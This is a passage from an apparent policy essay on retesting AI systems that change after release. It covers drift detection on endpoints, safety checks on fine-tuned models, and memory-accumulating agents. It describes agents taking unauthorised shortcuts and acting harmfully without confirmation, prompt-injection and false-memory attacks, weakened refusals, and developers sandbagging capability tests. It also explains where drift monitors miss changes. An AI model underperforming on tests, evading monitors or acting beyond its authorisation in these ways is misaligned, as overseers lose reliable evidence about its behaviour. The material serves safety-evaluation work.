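For a device with a single job, this looks practical. Suppose a hospital's copy of the feeding-tube software updated itself every night. The manufacturer could keep a sealed set of X-rays for which specialists had agreed where each tube was. After each update, the software would read the whole set, and if its sensitivity fell below the pass mark, the hospital would go back to the previous night's version. Once the specialists have labelled the X-rays, each test needs only computing time, so every hospital could test its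 own copy.

Developers who see the results of the same test again and again gradually learn what is in the sealed test set, and a system can end up tuned to it. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. It also asks how they will keep their data up to date as patients and equipment change. Replacing the test cases to deal with either problem makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

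### Why the method doesn't carry over to a general-purpose agent

The manufacturer of feeding-tube software can write a list of changes because the software does one thing. The developer of the hosted coding agent described earlier, which has 100,000 customers, could state in a plan that the agent will revise its notes daily, but this describes only how the agent will change. The FDA would want to know what the agent is meant to become, with figures for its performance, and nobody knows what the agent will learn from a year of one customer's work.

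Local adaptation has the same problem. The ventilator manufacturer can name the local factor as a particular group of patients at particular sites, whereas for the coding agent it is everything the customer asks the agent to do.

Some dangerous tasks have clear answers, which weakens the objection that there is no reference standard. A tester can check whether an exploit gets into the target system as reliably as a radiologist can check a feeding tube. But the range of tasks is a problem, because a good result on one set of exploits is little evidence about whether the system would help with a biological weapon, or even with exploits for a kind of software that the testers left out. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept testing after every learning step for systems that learn well-defined tasks, but not for general-purpose ones.

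I think the biggest difference is in what counts as passing.

A medical device must score at or above a set mark, and higher scores are always welcome. An AI agent passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low, so a plan for an agent would need maximum scores as well as minimum ones. A device manufacturer that needs a high score has every reason to bring out the software's best performance, but an AI developer that needs a low score can get one by testing half-heartedly. The FDA's practice of letting manufacturers run their own tests under an approved protocol would therefore be much less reliable for an agent.

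The two products also differ in who controls the changes. A device manufacturer retrains the software and tests it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that learning in use would give some of this control to users, most of whom know far less about testing than the developers do. In his version of the CodeBot problem, a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory slowly makes a model better at helping with biological weapons through its ordinary work. The developer could test for this only by examining that customer's copy, and he warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns.

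### What developers could still borrow

Wilf-Townsend suggests regulators might instead look at how developers allow their models to change. That would resemble the boundaries the FDA recommends for automatic updates. The plan for a coding agent might let it store facts about a customer's projects and preferences, but not write its own tools or connect itself to new services. The developer could enforce these limits in ordinary software, without predicting what the agent would learn.

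Such limits are much less certain to keep the agent's behaviour within bounds. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives reason to think that a memory containing only permitted, harmless notes could still make an agent less safe. A plan for an agent would also depend on whether regulators will be able to permit some kinds of learning and not others, which Wilf-Townsend leaves open.

Composer is a better fit because Cursor already tests each checkpoint before release, which is much of what a modification protocol requires. For something like an FDA plan, Cursor would also have to publish its pass marks, compare each checkpoint with the original version as well as the previous one, let an outside body review the plan, and add a dangerous-capability test with a maximum allowed score. Cursor releases versions so often that it would have to automate that test, or run it on only some versions and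 release the others without it.

Even a plan this simple requires somebody to know when the software has changed. Cursor knows because it makes the changes and can keep the old versions. A hospital or law firm that rents a general-purpose model over the internet may not know, because the provider can change the model without the customer doing anything.

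## Detecting that a deployed model has changed

Customers send requests to a rented model through an endpoint, an internet address that can stay the same when the model behind it changes. A provider may move the model to other hardware, fine-tune it, or quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it costs less to run. Customers can notice such changes only from the model's answers, which vary for the same question even when nothing has changed. Any rule that requires a retest "when the system has changed" therefore needs a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

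### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts and, for each one, collects ten answers from the endpoint under test and ten from a reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same endpoint a month earlier. The auditor compares two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers within one set.

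Suppose an auditor collects one set of 50-token answers from the reference model and another from the deployed model. Two answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average, but two from different sets match in only 10. Leaving out a scaling factor, the test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4, and it would be close to 0 if the models were the same. To check whether a value of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor draws many pairs of samples from the reference alone and counts how often they produce a value at least that large.

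With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, though it was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantisation. (Watermarking puts a hidden statistical pattern into a model's text.) More than half the time, the test also detected a model trained for one pass on a small set of programming examples. The test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on one subject had changed the model's answers on another.

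In summer 2024, Gao and her co-authors tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" was statistically distinguishable from the official one. The paper warned that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

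### Cheaper tests that need only one token

A dollar is cheap for one audit, but not for hourly monitoring of hundreds of services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using log probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. The test has four steps:

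1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output with its log probabilities, and repeat this ten times.
2. Do the same later, or at another endpoint.
3. For each token, take the average log probability in each batch and the gap between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean gap over all tokens.
4. Mix the two batches, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a gap at least as large.

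The repeats are necessary because log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, partly depending on what other traffic the machine is handling.

The team tested log-probability tracking and two other methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It measured accuracy as the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5. Log-probability tracking got 0.915, and a year of hourly tests would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing got 0.670 and would cost $146, while a test based on 100 algebra questions got 0.878 and would cost $332. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it had more difficulty with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

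The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with open weights. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. We therefore don't know how many of the 37 were real, or how many changes the method missed.

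Providers can also make this monitoring impossible. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. The method searches for border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, even after a small change in the weights. With a border input, random fluctuations produce sometimes one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens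 stops appearing.

The simplest rule is to declare a change whenever a token appears in one batch but not the other. Suppose two tokens are tied, the reference has 50 samples and the new batch has three. If the model hasn't changed, there is still a 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% chance that all three new samples are the same token, which causes a false alarm. Ten new samples would reduce this to about 0.2%. If the model has changed and now gives only one of the tokens, the rule misses the change only if all 50 reference samples were that token, which practically never happens. The team averaged over five prompts and, on live services, counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

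Over 23 days the team found eight such changes on 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who had tested the old model would have been relying on results for a model no longer in use.

These methods suit an outsider, such as a regulator, who wants to know whether a provider still serves the base model that testers examined. They are much less useful for systems that adapt to each user. In the earlier example of 100,000 hosted agents, every agent runs on the same endpoint, so a test of that endpoint would reveal nothing about their separate memories. An auditor could send the letter "x" through one customer's agent, but the agent would have no reason to load its notes on that customer's servers. For Cursor, the methods would be too sensitive,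 because a detector that notices one step of fine-tuning would raise an alarm at every release of Composer, when the company already knows the model has changed.

### Running the same requests through two versions

An operator with access to both versions of a system can compare them on a fixed list of requests, called a regression set. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this purpose:

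D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here x is a request, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes of the old and new versions for that request. Each outcome is one of four broad types: answering, declining, passing the request to a person, or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two outcomes differ. The operator estimates it as the share of requests in the regression set for which they do.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 requests through an agent before and after an update, with these invented results:

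| Before the update | After the update | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | Answered | 30 |
| Answered | Declined | 30 |
| Passed to a person | Authorised an action | 5 |
| Any outcome | Same outcome | 935 |

D is 65/1,000, or 6.5%. The agent declines as many requests as before, so comparing overall refusal rates would have shown no change. The five new authorisations are only 0.5% of the set but are probably the most important change. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat a value above zero as a reason to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, since some changes may be improvements.

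Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic misses changes in what an answer contains. If CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, gives a useless answer about a software vulnerability in January and a working exploit in June, both outcomes are recorded as "answer" and D is 0. The statistic is therefore much better at detecting changes in propensity than in capability. Abbas and colleagues recommend also scoring whether answers are correct, and adding new kinds of request at each update. Their framework is conceptual and they present no data, so the statistic's error rates are unknown.

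Random variation also complicates the statistic. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 requests are borderline, and the agent declines each of them half the time. Two runs of an unchanged agent would then disagree on about 20 of them, giving a D of 2%. The operator needs to compare the old version with itself first, to learn what D to expect when nothing has changed.

When people judge the results, a change of reviewers can look like a change in the system. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews between March and August 2026. One reviewer, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than his colleague. As a result, the raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the scores adjusted for this difference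 rose by 0.102. Zhang and Esposito recommend having two reviewers score the same part of every batch, and treating a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer.

### Limits on drift, and why distance misleads

In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposed "drift bounds". A deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of the state that testers examined, and it would automatically go back for testing if it drifted further. He described this as one of several ideas that nobody had fully developed, and he didn't specify the distance. It could be one of the statistics above or, for a system whose weights change, the distance between the old and new weights.

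The distance a model's weights have moved is not a good measure of danger. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to their original values. Between two points in the training, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Ordinary harmless training moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit of 1.5 would have stopped the harmless model and passed the harmful one.

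The distance between answers has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues found that it explained only about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints differed in accuracy on programming problems. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart because they gave different wrong answers. In the log-probability study, one alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

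A short addition to an agent's memory can cause the opposite error, a missed change. Suppose the memory holds 50,000 words and the agent adds a 20-word note that the customer has approved security testing on all its servers and that there is no need to ask again. The note may lead the agent to attack a system without asking anyone, but it adds only 0.04% to the memory. If three of the 1,000 requests in the regression set concern servers, the note can raise D by at most 0.3 percentage points, well below the 2% that random variation produced in the earlier example.

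A better measure would focus on the parts of a system that matter for safety. Barez suggests identifying the features inside a model that implement refusals and checking whether they survive each update, which might detect damage before the model's behaviour changes. He says the tools for this don't yet exist. Even if they did, intact refusal features would not show whether the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities, and a note in a model's memory can make it refuse less without changing its weights.

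### Thresholds, false alarms and slow drift

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when tests are frequent. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year for one endpoint.

The problem is worse across many instances. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 hosted agents have changed in a dangerous way, and a detector catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One round would give 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be correct. If human experts tested every flagged agent, they would spend most of their time on harmless ones. An automated second test could remove many of the false alarms first.

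To limit false alarms, the log-probability team raised an alarm only when its statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, instead add up the evidence from successive tests. Their system sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In controlled trials with hourly tests, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantisation at the next test, but it took 18 tests to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live monitoring, one provider's version of the Kimi K2 model triggered an alarm almost every time, while the version hosted by the model's developer triggered none. Alarms this frequent are useless for deciding when to retest, but they do show that results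 from one host may not apply to another.

Whether a detector notices slow drift depends mainly on its baseline. The log-probability team compared each day's results with the previous day's, so a change spread evenly over three months might never trigger an alarm. Leshin and his co-authors keep the same baseline until an alarm, which lets gradual change add up, but then replace it with the latest results. After several alarms, their method no longer measures how far the model has moved from the safety-tested version. The RADE statistic doesn't measure this either, because it compares consecutive versions. Gradual change can matter even when every step is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data moved a model's weights, step by step, in directions associated with unsafe behaviour.

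A permanent baseline would reveal gradual drift, but a system that learns every day will eventually cross any fixed limit. I think a sensible compromise is to move the baseline only when a snapshot passes a full safety test, not whenever an alarm goes off. The operator would then always know how far the system had moved since it last passed a full test.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested sudden and gradual drift in a simulation with an image classifier. Gradual drift took longer to detect (19 steps against 15) and to recover from (72 against 58). This suggests that slow drift can be detected if it eventually becomes large, but the result may not carry over to language models.

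Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly test results for the interview agent go out of date. The agent's reliability changed between the firm's logged releases, although a changing mix of candidates may explain some of this. After about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's current reliability was as large as the biggest change from any release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes.

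One derivation gives the best interval between tests as h = √(2c/(κq)), where c is the cost of a round of testing, κ is the cost of being uncertain, and q is the rate at which unexplained change accumulates. If a system drifts four times as fast, the interval should halve. The formula assumes that sampling error is small. Using it for dangerous capabilities would also require an estimate of q, which can only come from testing the same adapted system repeatedly. Until such estimates exist, a calendar rule like Anthropic's rests on judgement.

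### Events that could trigger a test

An operator can also use events that its own software records instead of detecting change statistically. Memory size is the easiest to measure, but it appears to be untested as a trigger for safety testing, and the 20-word note shows why it would be a poor one. It might still help the operator choose which instances to examine first.

New tools are a better candidate because they immediately add to what an agent can do and the operator can log each one, though an agent may also start using its existing tools differently. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) offers a drift score for this. It calibrates a limit on risk using weighted records of past runs, then calculates how many records effectively support that limit. A low number is a warning that the old results no longer apply. The method's guarantee is approximate and is weakest when a system has moved into a new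 situation, which is likely after it gets a powerful new tool.

New skills have been tested more, but for performance rather than danger. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, a coding agent's proposed changes to its skills must pass a gate, which uses tests hidden from the program that proposes the changes. The expected effect of a proposal is παG − (1 − π)βL, where π is the share of proposals that are beneficial, α and β are the chances that the gate accepts a beneficial and a harmful one, and G and L are the sizes of the gain and the loss. If 99% of new skills are beneficial and the gate accepts 80% of those, but a harmful skill's loss is 1,000 times a beneficial skill's gain, the gate has to stop more than 92% of harmful skills for the expected effect to be positive. A second check helps only if it catches harmful skills that the first one misses. Two independent checks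 that each let through 10% of harmful skills would together let through 1%, but two that make the same mistakes would still let through 10%.

Changes to shared memory should have their own trigger for retesting. Shared memory also takes less work to test than private memory, because one test of the shared notes covers part of what has changed for many users, though not how those notes combine with each user's private ones. This trigger, too, appears to be untested.

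There is some evidence that incidents and complaints can help detect changes in a deployed model. Support tickets about the interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, consistent with reviewers' rising scores. But users complain about failures, and are unlikely to complain that an agent has become unusually good at breaking into computers. Complaints would therefore be a reasonable trigger for retesting reliability but a poor one for retesting dangerous capabilities.

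Even good triggers can fire too often. An agent that rewrites its memory every night and adds skills every week would set off some of them almost constantly, and the operator would have to choose which changes justify a full test. Detecting changes is easier for providers that let customers fine-tune a model, because they know when each new version is created and can test it before anyone uses it.

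## Customer fine-tuning: testing every adapted model before use

OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers fine-tune rented models, and both test each adapted model before the customer can use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company checks all fine-tuned models. This is the nearest existing practice to testing every customer's version of a system that changes after release. It has worked on a large scale, and OpenAI has reported that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service.

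A customer starts with a file of example requests and good answers, such as support questions with the replies its best staff would write. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Training takes minutes or hours, and an example job in OpenAI's guide took about 15 minutes. The result is a new model whose weights stay fixed until the customer pays for another job.

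### Why harmless training needs a safety test

Most customers don't want to make a model dangerous, but there is still reason to test their models. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in the models they tested. A retailer could train a model to write better product descriptions and end up with one that refuses less often when asked for help with a crime. A model learns to refuse through training, so it isn't surprising that more training can weaken that behavior, particularly if every example in the customer's file shows the model complying.

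Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) described customer fine-tuning as fundamentally at odds with the guardrails in the base model. The brief also discussed the argument that a model shouldn't count as high-risk if its provider has trained it to refuse high-risk requests. That argument is much less convincing if customers can weaken the refusals, even by accident.

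*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* found weight changes after harmless fine-tuning that support the same conclusion, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary customer's job does serious damage. OpenAI and Microsoft must have a good idea of how often this happens, since they know how many customers' models fail their tests, but neither gives a failure rate in its documentation.

### Screening, testing and blocking

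Microsoft describes its procedure in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training starts, it scans the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure.

OpenAI also screens training files, although its guide covers only the later test of the finished model. In a post on the company's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, one developer complained that OpenAI had refused a file as unsafe even though almost all of it had passed OpenAI's public moderation service, which checks text for harmful content. Another developer had the same experience and called the screening overly strict.

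Once training ends, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. It uses the same approach for its base language models. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content, propaganda and advice on illicit acts. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails any of them. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds, and neither company gives the figures in its guide.

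Microsoft also limits what it learns about its customers. It runs the test in a private workspace for each customer, doesn't store the training data for it, and keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This is a useful precedent for testing agents that store a customer's private notes. However, a provider that keeps only the verdict can't compare results between versions or tell whether a customer's models are gradually getting worse.

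A single fine-tuning job can produce several usable models, because OpenAI and Microsoft both save a checkpoint after each epoch (one full pass through the training data) and let customers use the last three. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that if a customer pauses a job, the resulting checkpoint becomes available only after safety evaluations. OpenAI says it tests "the resulting model" but doesn't say whether it tests the other checkpoints separately. If it doesn't, its testing doesn't cover every model a customer can use.

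### How much a pass is worth

Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* defines the defect rate used in its general safety evaluations as the percentage of test cases that exceed a threshold on a severity scale. Microsoft doesn't state that the fine-tuning check uses exactly this formula, but its description of an "acceptable rate" suggests something similar.

Suppose a provider sends each model 200 test requests and blocks any model that gives harmful answers to more than 5% of them. The base model gives two harmful answers (1%). A customer's version gives eight (4%) and passes, despite having four times the base model's rate. The customer then trains that version further, as both companies allow, and the next model gives 12 harmful answers (6%), so the provider blocks it. The fixed pass mark prevents a long series of small losses from going unnoticed, as the fixed targets did for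 Fibresolve. But the provider would notice the fourfold increase only if it also compared the customer's version with the base model.

A test result can change even when the model hasn't. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a model trained to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's test. The developer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and the resulting model failed too. A forum reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Microsoft notes that identical settings can, in rare cases, produce different models, but given the reply, a fault in OpenAI's testing is more likely. A provider comparing results over time therefore needs to record which version of the test it used. Zhang and Esposito similarly recommended treating a new AI judge as a new reviewer.

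Customers whose models fail can change their data and try again. OpenAI tells them which categories to work on, and Microsoft advises them to review their data and resubmit the job. Retrying is reasonable for an honest customer with a few bad examples, but a pass after several attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, because the customer may have fixed only what the test measures. The FDA is stricter with device makers, which may test again only if they find that the cause of the failure was unrelated to their plan.

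According to *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), some harmful adaptation can pass checks of this kind. The paper also discusses defences that change the training itself, for example by adding safety examples to the customer's data. These defences might prevent some of the damage, but the provider would still need to test whether they had worked.

### What the checks leave out

Most of these tests measure propensity, meaning whether a model produces harmful content when a tester prompts it to. The result depends largely on whether the model refuses. None of OpenAI's 13 categories specifically covers biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyber attacks. The closest is "illicit", for which OpenAI's example is how to shoplift.

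A test that only counted harmful answers would not measure capability, even if it had a category for cyber attacks, because, like the RADE statistic, it would count a useless exploit the same as a working one. To measure capability, a tester would have to set difficult tasks, try to draw out the model's best performance and check whether the answers were right. A security company that trained a model on its own reports of software flaws, for lawful work, could make it much better at finding them without causing it to fail any category.

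This gap has a reasonable defence. A developer can fine-tune its own model on dangerous material before release, test its capabilities, and treat the result as a rough upper limit on what customers could achieve. If the developer's best attempt is harmless, a shop's chatbot fine-tuned on 50 examples probably is too. Expert testing is also too expensive to repeat for every customer's model. The defence is weakest for customers who have better data than the developer, such as the pharmaceutical company in Wilf-Townsend's example, because no general test before release could reproduce what a model would learn from unpublished laboratory results.

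It also depends on the customer's base model. For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, OpenAI lists only versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Microsoft offers GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers, so a customer can train it to succeed at difficult tasks. A Microsoft post from May 2026 described this as "gated GA", meaning a general release with restricted access. Restricting access is sensible, since a capability gain matters more in a stronger model. However, Microsoft names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 when describing its safety check. It probably tests newer OpenAI models too, because its current guide mentions safety evaluations for paused jobs, but the guide doesn't describe any added test of dangerous capabilities.

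Monitoring models in use could fill part of the gap in testing. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI classifies requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. It can also block a single end user if the customer has attached an identifier to each person's requests, and says it may currently do so for suspicious biological or chemical activity. The models OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning are versions of GPT-4.1, and it does not state that this monitoring covers them once they are fine-tuned.

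Neither company's check covers the whole product. Microsoft advises customers to give a fine-tuned model the same standing instructions in use as in training, because it might otherwise perform differently. But Microsoft describes its safety test only as a simulated conversation and doesn't mention the customer's instructions or tools. A customer could connect a model that passed the test to a payment system, which would let the model do things nobody had tested.

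### A service that is closing

OpenAI is shutting down its self-service fine-tuning platform. The dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later update by OpenAI.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New jobs for organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
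| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their fine-tuned versions |

A customer that trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last possible day will normally have about a week to use it. Microsoft is keeping its service open longer. In February 2026, it said that customers could run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, and in May it listed nine models for fine-tuning besides GPT-4o and GPT-5. Four of these are open models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen. Microsoft's description of its safety check does not mention the open models.

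OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning may reduce the share of adapted systems that anyone tests. Microsoft recommends fine-tuning partly because a customer can train on more examples than fit in a prompt, but that advantage matters less now that some models can take in a million tokens at once. Customers who give up fine-tuning may put their examples into prompts, skills and memory instead. These can also change a model's behaviour, but neither company describes a check that a new prompt must pass before a customer can use it.

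### Why the method works for jobs but not for memories

Testing every version works because fine-tuning is a discrete job. The provider does the training, so it knows when the model has changed and doesn't need statistical methods to detect it. That matters at Microsoft, which fine-tunes with LoRA, the kind of change that log-probability tracking had more difficulty detecting. The provider can also hold back the finished model until the test ends, and a slightly longer wait matters little to a customer who has already waited for the training. After that the weights don't change, so one test covers every later use of that version unless its instructions or tools change.

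An agent that writes to its own memory has no such moment between training and use. It can make a note and act on it five minutes later. Even nightly tests would examine the memory only after it had influenced a day's work, and the agent would start changing it again the next morning.

Fine-tuning would also require far fewer tests than daily memory updates. If each of the 100,000 customers in the earlier example fine-tuned a model once a month, and each test took an hour, the provider would need about 137 tests running at all times, compared with about 4,170 for daily memory updates. Customers would probably fine-tune less often than that, since they would have to prepare data and pay for training each time.

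When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1, the fine-tuned versions stop working too. A customer that wants a replacement from a fine-tuning service has to train a new model, which the provider tests. A memory store, by contrast, can move to the next base model without a new test.

Providers could still use the method where memory changes in batches. Anthropic's dreaming process already lets a person review the rewritten memories. Anthropic could run a short automated refusal test at that point and keep the old memories if the agent failed with the new ones. Cursor could do the same for any version of Composer that it trains for a particular organisation. The test would miss the notes an agent writes between rewrites. It would also share the main weakness of the fine-tuning checks, because an agent could pass it while becoming much more capable. Providers could afford to test for dangerous capabilities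 as well in only some of their customers' agents.

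## Sampling personal agents, and what a random sample misses

A company with too many adapted agents to test each one can test a random sample and infer what the rest are like, as pollsters do with voters. How much it learns depends on how widely the agents differ, and on whether it is worried about the typical agent or the most dangerous one. Personal agents are difficult on both counts because each works for one person, often for months, with access to that person's files, accounts and messages.

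### How copies of the same agent come to differ

OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal agent, was the most widely deployed system of this kind in early 2026. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides what an OpenClaw agent accumulates into three groups of files. Skills are scripts with instructions for using them. Identity files hold the agent's character, operating rules and a profile of its owner. A memory file holds facts and preferences the agent has learned. The agent loads these files at the start of every session and can rewrite them as it works. The owner can also edit them.

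Owners can add skills from online marketplaces, which by May 2026 offered more than a million, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Agents can also add skills themselves. *VeriGrey* (2026) reported that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's companion marketplace, lets an agent find and install other skills as it needs them. Two agents that started with identical files could therefore have different abilities a week later, even if neither owner chose to change them.

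In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory measured how much accumulated memory can change a model's behaviour. They gave 11 language models 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a list of past actions, the feedback those actions received, and a new request. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the response was unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe responses without and with the memories for four of the models.

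| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The models had picked up shortcuts that had earned good feedback, such as offering refunds that nobody had authorised. A new GPT-5.2 agent and one with this history would handle the same service requests in opposite ways. The team designed the histories, so the figures don't show how often real customers' agents would go wrong. Each percentage also seems to be based on only ten cases, so one answer moves it by ten points.

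The same team also tested agents that collect tools. In 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for one task, stored it, and later faced a similar but more sensitive task. Depending on the model, it reused the stored tool with an unsafe result in 24% to 56% of cases. In another 371 cases, the agent searched for code and found a repository containing malicious code, which it accepted in 82% to 95% of cases. The rate was zero for every model before the team switched on this kind of learning, but an agent that can't collect tools would be very unlikely to fail these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been unaffected by the memories, but it reused unsafe tools in 40% of cases.

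Liu and colleagues also let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents can read, post and comment. The agents ran on four open models, and their starting instructions showed low, medium or high concern for security. Some models read the posts without changing their own instructions. Others rewrote theirs, and the agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 was particularly active. Agents that started with the most cautious instructions mostly kept them.

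The team then took the instructions that one MiniMax agent had rewritten, gave them to all four models, and tried 30 attacks in which a web page contains orders meant for the agent. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B, and from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1. The agents became slightly safer, probably because of what the MiniMax agent had read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 were about safety awareness.

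This result is limited evidence, because it covers one set of rewritten instructions and only 30 attacks. The agents also stored what they had learned in six kinds of place, including logs, new text files and changed program code, but the team tested only the instructions. Still, together with the memory experiment, the result suggests that we can't predict even the direction of the change without knowing what an agent has experienced.

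An agent's files can affect its safety more than the choice of model does. Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw with four models and live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files, and counted how often the agent took a harmful action without asking for confirmation. With clean files, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, at 36.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 10%. After the team planted false memories, Opus 4.6 reached 44.2%. These were deliberate attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary use. Still, Opus 4.6 with false memories did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro with clean files, and a test of the four base models would have ranked Opus 4.6 as safer.

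### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the company with 100,000 hosted agents picks 300 at random, saves a copy of each one's state and runs a dangerous-capability test on every copy. None of them fails. The company wants to know how many of the untested agents could still be dangerous.

Let p be the share of all agents that would fail. A randomly chosen agent passes with probability 1 − p, and all 300 pass with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If 500 of the agents were dangerous (p = 0.5%), the company would still get a clean result 22% of the time. With 1,000 dangerous agents (p = 1%), it would get one 4.9% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

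(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

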